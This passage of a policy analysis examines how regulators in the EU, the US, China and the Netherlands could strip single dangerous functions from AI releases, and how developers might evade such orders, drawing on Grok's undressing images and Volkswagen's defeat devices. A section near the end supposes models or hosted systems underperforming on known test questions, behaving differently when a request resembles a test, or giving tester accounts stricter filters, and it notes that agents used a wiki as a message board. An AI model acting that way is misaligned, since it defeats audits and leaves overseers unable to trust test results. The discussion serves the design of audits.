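A limit on customers has practical advantages over a limit on functions. The developer doesn't have to separate a dangerous capability from the rest of the model, officials can check compliance against a list, and the government gets time to test the model. But everyone who isn't on the list loses the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones, so the harm grows quickly if the limit lasts. A thirteen-day wait does little harm to most people, but it could seriously hurt a company competing with an approved customer.

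The request to OpenAI had no published legal basis, but the company had just seen the government act against Anthropic. Kessler made that connection in July, when a congressman asked how officials could get the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its own terms, but it left in place the export powers that made a voluntary request hard to refuse.

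### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has a clearer legal route to a partial override than American officials had in June. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the four articles that contain the main powers. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because these powers were written for models, not features.

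| What the Commission can do | Article | Could it target one part? |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Yes, by asking about a feature |
| Test a model, or have others test it | 92 | Yes, by testing one capability |
| Make a provider meet its basic duties | 93 | Rarely, since these mostly concern paperwork |
| Seek measures that reduce a risk | 93 | Probably |
| Restrict a model's availability | 93 | Possibly |
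| Have a model withdrawn or recalled | 93 | No |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 | No |

The EU AI Act's basic duties include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Risk-reducing measures could include adding a classifier, removing a tool or limiting a capability to vetted users.

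A restriction on availability might also block only part of a release. Cornelißen tells software developers that it could mean certain versions or functions are missing in the EU. But Article 93 refers to restricting the availability of the model, so a provider could argue that the Commission may keep a model off the market but not redesign it.

The measures run roughly from mild to severe, but the Commission doesn't have to try them in that order. The text on the AI Act Service Desk lets it act "where necessary and appropriate", so a recall should be harder to justify when a filter would be enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, but doesn't have to. Cornelißen expects it to do so in most cases.

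Article 93 lets the Commission seek measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but it does not attach that condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it sets fewer conditions for removing a model than for requiring changes to it. This may matter little in practice, since the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary without evidence of a serious risk.

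Suppose the Commission tested a model and found that it could write working exploits for hospital software. The AI Office could open a dialogue, and the developer might offer to block exploit writing in the EU and report its classifier's error rates each month. The Commission could then make that offer binding. This would resemble the end of the Fable 5 dispute, except that a formal decision would state what the developer had to do. Providers would also have the procedural rights that EU law gives companies in market surveillance cases, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

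### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has begun by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most heavily regulated group, had to answer additional questions. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

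By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear whether the testing was a formal evaluation under Article 92, which could support an order to reduce a systemic risk.

The next day, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

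As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the Commission has used Article 93 against a model or any part of one. The power may still have an effect, as a governor's veto can even when it is rarely used. A developer might weaken a feature after an informal conversation, and nobody outside would know why. Four months is also a short time to request information, test a model and negotiate.

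### Forbidding one function by law

A legislature can also ban a function in every product, without waiting for an official to review a release. The EU did this in the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July. Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent.

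The ability to produce such material is not enough to make a system illegal. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule in either of two cases:

1. The system is intended to produce the material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photographs.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

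The second case applies to general image tools. If ordinary users can repeatedly get a nude picture of a colleague by rewording a request, the law bars the provider from offering the tool in the EU. The provider can keep selling it for other uses if it adds safeguards that reliably prevent this. The provider decides how to remove the forbidden function, but if it fails, it can lose the right to sell the whole system.

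Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, safeguards can be imperfect if they reflect the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited results. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. William Fry thinks a provider would find it hard to rely only on terms of use that forbid the material. The recitals don't set an acceptable failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how reliable a filter must be.

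The ban is much narrower than removing "editing images of real people" from the four-part example. It doesn't cover most satire, or edits that change neither the exposure of intimate parts nor the nature of the sexual activity, and the recitals exclude cartoons and physically impossible scenes. A narrow rule preserves more of the feature's value, but providers will probably block more than the law requires. A classifier can recognise a sexual image of a real person but can't determine whether that person consented, so the safest filter would also reject consensual images.

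Open weights raise a different difficulty, because people who download a model can alter its safeguards. If they could turn off a filter by changing one setting, the provider would probably fail the test. The outcome is less clear if they had to retrain the model first, since retraining might count as a significant technical modification.

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that undress people. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers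 don't yet have final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

This kind of ban avoids some of the problems with the June order. Every provider faces the same rule, and companies had more than four months' notice. But a legislature moves too slowly to deal with a capability that testers discovered last week, and it can't adjust the rule for each model. A ban works best for a function that almost everyone agrees is harmful and that other features don't need. Exploit writing is a much worse candidate because it overlaps with repairing code.

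### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The prohibited exports would include AI tools that can attack sensitive systems.

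China's Commerce Ministry said it was worried that terrorists or other groups might obtain technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* also reports two concessions to open-source developers. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and some open-source exports would get automatic licences once the developer registered them.

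The draft targets a capability, but it would also control entire models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads it as requiring a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of a large model that meets any of three thresholds:

- training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
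- a place in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use, safety or efficiency.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had reached the second. Removing a model's cyber capabilities might therefore exempt it from the ban but not from the licence requirement. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters would still need permission for publication because of its size, even if it had little hacking ability.

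As in the American order, the restriction depends on where the technology goes, so a Chinese company could presumably keep offering the full cyber capabilities at home. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, though a provider might get an automatic licence if it used its own infrastructure there.

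One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of all 40 technologies while the ministries prepare the final rules. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list with such an interim system, and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. Public consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal.

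### What Chinese developers changed

By then, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest Qwen. The draft may have caused these changes, but the evidence for that is mostly their timing.

Tencent released Hy4 in the first half of November, about two to five weeks after the ministries published their proposal. That was probably enough time to add a filter or train the model to refuse more requests, but probably not enough to remove hacking material from the training data and train a large model again. If Tencent retrained the model this way, it must have decided to do so before the proposal appeared, perhaps because it knew the proposal was coming or had its own concerns. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a point where they could do real harm.

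Developers had other reasons to be careful. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing its weights in August, two months before the proposal. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. American companies were already restricting their most capable models, and Beijing was preparing new safety standards for developers.

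Alibaba's decision to keep the weights private is the hardest to interpret. It makes it harder for attackers to remove safeguards, but it also keeps a valuable model away from competitors. Alibaba could equally have been responding to the proposed licence for very large models, which would apply even if Qwen had no dangerous cyber abilities.

But ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the final rules arrive, because it exempts technology that is already public. To find out whether the proposal reduced cyber risk, researchers would need to test models released before and after it, including any that developers released early, and compare the versions sold in China with those available abroad.

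## How developers could evade a partial rejection

After a partial rejection, the developer still controls the product's design, name and updates, and often its test results. It can follow the wording of an order while leaving users some or all of the forbidden function. Users can also keep that function by accident if a filter doesn't work, and outsiders usually can't distinguish evasion from a faulty filter without the company's internal records.

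The table lists eight ways a forbidden function could survive.

| How the function survives | Evidence | Counter-rule | Main cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer merges it with a valued part | Documented for bills, possible for AI | Fix the list of parts before review | Late design changes become harder |
| The developer adds another part to sacrifice | Possible | Judge each part separately | Officials lose a bargaining tool |
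| The developer renames it | Possible | Define the function by what it does | The definition may cover harmless uses |
| An update restores it | Possible | Retest after significant changes | Updates take longer |
| Another product or company offers it | Documented gap with Grok, motive unknown | Cover every product and bar equivalent replacements | Developers must monitor their customers |
| The developer blocks it only in some countries | Documented with Grok | Protect residents wherever the user is | One country's rule affects users elsewhere |
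| The filter is weak | Documented with Grok, intent not shown | Make the developer prove removal | Tests are expensive and never complete |
| The developer understates it in tests | Documented with Volkswagen, possible for AI | Test without warning | Regulators need their own testers |

### Bundling in the four-part release

In the four-part example, an overseer who can reject single parts rejects exploit writing and image editing, and the public gets 60. Suppose the developer instead submits coding and exploit writing as one feature called "software engineering", with no way to switch off one without the other.

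| Part as submitted | Value | Harm | Net | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with exploit writing | 70 | 50 | 20 | Keep |
| Web browsing | 25 | 15 | 10 | Keep |
| Editing images of real people | 5 | 15 | −10 | Strike |
| What the public gets | 95 | 65 | 30 | |

The public now gets 30 units instead of 60. A whole-release veto would have produced 20, so bundling cuts the benefit of partial override from 40 units to 10. The developer can eliminate the remaining 10 by adding image editing to the same feature. The bundle would then have a value of 75 and a harm of 65, so the overseer would keep it. The public would get 10 from the bundle and 10 from browsing, the same total as under a whole-release veto.

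Bundling doesn't protect very harmful parts. The overseer will keep bundled coding and exploit writing only if exploit writing does less than 60 units of harm. If it does 70, the developer risks losing coding as well, so it has good reason to separate the two before submitting them.

Legislators have bundled provisions to protect them from governors' partial vetoes. With AI, it is harder to tell whether capabilities are bundled as a tactic or because of a technical limit, since repairing code and attacking it share steps. One useful test is whether the developer already sells the capabilities separately. If security firms get a version that writes exploits and the public gets one that doesn't, the developer can hardly claim that code repair and exploit writing are inseparable.

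An overseer could also agree on a list of parts with the developer before the review begins. A developer that later merged two of them would have to show that it couldn't offer one without the other. The overseer would still need to be able to add to the list, since some capabilities appear only during training. However, a developer that finds a better design late in the process may have to delay the release to get the list changed.

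A developer might also add a feature it doesn't want, such as a voice-cloning tool with a value of 1 and a harm of 30. The overseer strikes it, and the developer then asks for leniency on exploit writing. This might work on an overseer who trades concessions or has too few staff to review everything, but not on one who judges each part separately. Refusing to trade also has a drawback, since negotiation helped return Fable 5 to the market.

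### What happened to Grok's image tools

Regulators and courts have already pressed Elon Musk's company xAI to remove a single function from its chatbot, Grok. People can use Grok on the social network X, on its own website or in a separate app. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could ask Grok to edit images posted on the platform, and many asked it to undress people in photographs.

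The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites that estimate and describes the companies' response.

Around 4 January 2026, xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children, according to the companies. Around 9 January, it limited image generation to paying users. The restriction meant fewer people could misuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but it did not remove the function.

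On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction also applied to paying users, according to X's statement in DW. The next day Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January. On 16 January, *The Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to make short videos of real, fully clothed women stripping down to bikinis, and had been able to post them publicly on X.

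In a letter on 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that strict safeguards had been in place worldwide since at least 20 January. They "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online abuse, used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

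Offlimits had already sued. At the hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for malicious users' actions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The judge noted that the companies had claimed both that Grok could not generate child abuse material and that no safeguard could guarantee complete compliance.

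On 26 March, the court ruled for Offlimits. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) summarises the orders. The companies may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or produce child abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make the forbidden images. Both companies must explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The penalty for breaking the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

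### Who has to prove that the filter works

xAI had a fair point that no filter is perfect. One video proves that a filter can fail, but not how often. The companies were better placed to measure the failure rate, and the court found that they had not adequately shown their measures to be effective. Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt. This was a provisional ruling in urgent proceedings, but it shows how a court can make a developer prove that it has removed a function.

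On 11 February, Brazilian authorities had judged the measures X reported insufficient to fix Grok's flaws, partly because of a similar lack of evidence from the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026).

None of this proves that xAI meant the filters to fail. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and a team that small could easily build a poor filter by accident. She argues instead that the company, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, removed safeguards or never built them. She may be right, but regulators would need internal records to tell those motives from incompetence.

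The two main investigations remain unresolved. The European Commission opened one on 26 January 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome on 3 December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October and had not reached a finding. X did respond to one problem immediately, changing its age checks when Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography.

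Requiring proof favours large developers, which can more easily pay for thousands of tests, and a test may measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* describes how, in 1937, an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A developer could likewise prove that its model refuses requests containing the word "exploit" without showing that it refuses to write exploits.

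Developers also need some information from testers to fix the faults that testers find. xAI's lawyers asked Offlimits for its exact prompts, account details, dates and results. Such details would help an engineer find the fault, but a company could also use them to block those prompts and little else. An overseer could share some examples of each type of failure and keep the rest secret for the next test.

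### Other products and other countries

The Dutch judge also noticed that the safeguards of 4 and 20 January covered Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not in the separate app. X had a button that sent users to Grok's app or website to edit an image, and Grok had a button that posted the result back to X. The effectiveness of a restriction in one product therefore depends on what the others allow.

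The law can have similar gaps. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share material with each other, so a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. Ofcom could, however, investigate what happened when such an image appeared on X.

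Companies may also leave a product out of their own risk reports. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, although she thinks the law required it to. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An overseer could prevent such omissions by deciding itself which products a report must cover.

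An order that bars a model from writing exploits should apply to every product through which the developer offers the model. It should also cover other companies that pay for access, since one of them could sell the forbidden feature under its own name. The developer would have to prohibit such sales in its contracts and look for violations, which could mean monitoring customers' confidential work.

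Limiting a function by region is legitimate if only some countries forbid it. In January, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where doing so is illegal. But a user in a country where it is legal can make such an image from a photograph of someone who lives where it isn't, and publish it worldwide. The lawyers' March letter described a wider restriction, with safeguards that apply worldwide.

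The Dutch order protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026), the winning side, concludes that Grok may not offer the function anywhere because it doesn't check where the people in the photographs live. xAI might instead try to comply by identifying Dutch residents, but that would require more personal data. Blocking the function everywhere would apply a Dutch rule to users in countries that never adopted it.

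Exploit writing creates the same problem, because a user abroad can attack a Dutch hospital. An overseer could require the developer to block the capability worldwide, but foreign governments might object, and a developer might prefer to leave a small market.

### New names, replacements and updates

A developer could remove a feature called "Exploit Writer" and add a "Security Validator" that does the same thing. Defining a forbidden function by what it does would prevent this. X's January announcement concerned image editing, and *The Guardian* was then able to make videos. The Dutch order covers any function that partly or wholly undresses someone without consent, so it applies whatever the function's name or file format. The EU's ban on such imagery also focuses on what a system produces.

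The wording of a partial rejection can still be too broad. A ban on "helping someone enter a computer without permission" would prevent many attacks, but it might also stop a model from explaining to a family how to recover a dead relative's files. Examples of permitted and forbidden requests would make the boundary clearer, though a developer could then look for cases the examples don't cover.

The EU addressed replacements in a 2024 case about TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the video app. Its rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. According to IRIS's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok launched the programme without the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024, and TikTok suspended the programme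 soon after.

On 5 August 2024, 105 days after the case began, the European Commission made two commitments by TikTok legally binding. TikTok promised to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch any other programme "which would circumvent the withdrawal", but it could keep the rest of the app (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

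TikTok's commitments barred a replacement programme only if it would circumvent the withdrawal. TikTok could presumably argue that a new programme with different rewards was acceptable, and the Commission would have to judge whether it created the same risk. The commitments also covered only the EU. A rewards programme is a component, though, so it is much easier to remove than a capability such as exploit writing.

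Testers could measure whether a replacement feature is equivalent to the banned one. Suppose the banned feature completed 80 of 100 attack tasks. If the replacement completes 75, the developer has hardly changed anything. If it completes 5 and mostly suggests repairs, the overseer should probably allow it. But testing every possible replacement would be slow, and an overly strict rule could prevent a developer from offering a safer design.

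An update can also restore a forbidden function, perhaps because the developer retrained the model for another purpose. Anthropic openly loosened its own cyber restrictions in September, but this was not evasion because no order required them. If one had, the overseer could have run the same secret tests on each update and ordered a full review only if the results changed significantly. An urgent security fix could be released before its review, although the function might return for a short period.

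### Volkswagen and behaviour under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass a test by recognising it. According to a notice of violation issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency on 18 September 2015, software in about 482,000 cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during these tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

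Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars that December, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three US felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

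The admission and the guilty plea established intent, which nobody has yet done for Grok's filters.

An AI developer that hosts its model and knows which accounts belong to testers could give those accounts a stricter filter than everyone else. It could also train the model to do badly on well-known test questions. A developer might be able to lower performance without users noticing. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 quietly less effective at some work, and publicly described this as a safeguard, but it abandoned the plan. A model might also respond differently to a request that resembles a test, even if nobody trained it to.

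Road tests helped expose Volkswagen because the researchers didn't rely on the official test. The nearest equivalent for AI is to send requests from ordinary accounts without warning the developer. Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok on 17 February (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Its researchers would use accounts and devices managed by Ofcom (Ofcom, *Transparency notice*, 2026). X could learn from the notice that the audit was coming, but would presumably have found it hard to identify the accounts.

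### Blocking the whole release

If a developer can't show that it has removed exploit writing, the overseer could block the whole release. But the developer may doubt that the overseer would do so, because in the four-part example the public still gets 30 if only image editing is removed and exploit writing remains.

A law could make the threat believable by requiring a block whenever the developer misses a deadline for proving removal. Suppose this persuades the developer to remove the function with probability *p*. The public gets 60 if the function is removed and nothing if the release is blocked, so it gets 60*p* on average. This is more than the 30 it would get with the function left in if *p* is more than one half. If exploit writing did 70 units of harm instead of 40, the public would get nothing from a release that included it, the same as from a block, so the overseer would have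 little reason not to block the release.

The block could also harm people who depend on an honest developer's product. A company might remove the capability but be unable to prove it, since no one can test every possible prompt. The law should therefore specify the tests and the acceptable failure rate in advance, and the block should end as soon as the developer meets them.

A fallback narrower than blocking the whole release would often disrupt users less. The Dutch court barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued, but users could presumably still ask Grok harmless questions elsewhere. The court's daily penalties are a weaker threat to a rich company, because they reach their €10 million limit after 100 days. The EPA's threat to withhold approval from new diesel models put much more of Volkswagen's business at risk.

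### What an audit would have to find

An audit could begin by testing the forbidden function directly. If 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests all fail, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests would succeed. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests. These figures apply only to requests like those in the sample, so skilled testers should also spend a fixed amount of time trying to get around the restriction.

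To show that partial orders hold, an audit of several orders and developers would have to find all of the following:

- The forbidden function stays below the agreed failure rate in every product, country and outside service that the order covers.
- The same secret requests get similar results from official test accounts and from ordinary ones that the developer can't identify.
- The results stay similar through several updates, including the release of a new model.
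- Former users of the function have not moved to an equivalent feature, whatever its name or whichever company sells it.
- The permitted parts still work well when testers examine the remaining product as a whole.
- Where developers merged parts or added ones that officials later struck, engineering records give a reason other than avoiding the order.

The last finding requires access to internal documents. The CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that the Commission told X to keep all its documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Those records might show what engineers knew about the filters and when.
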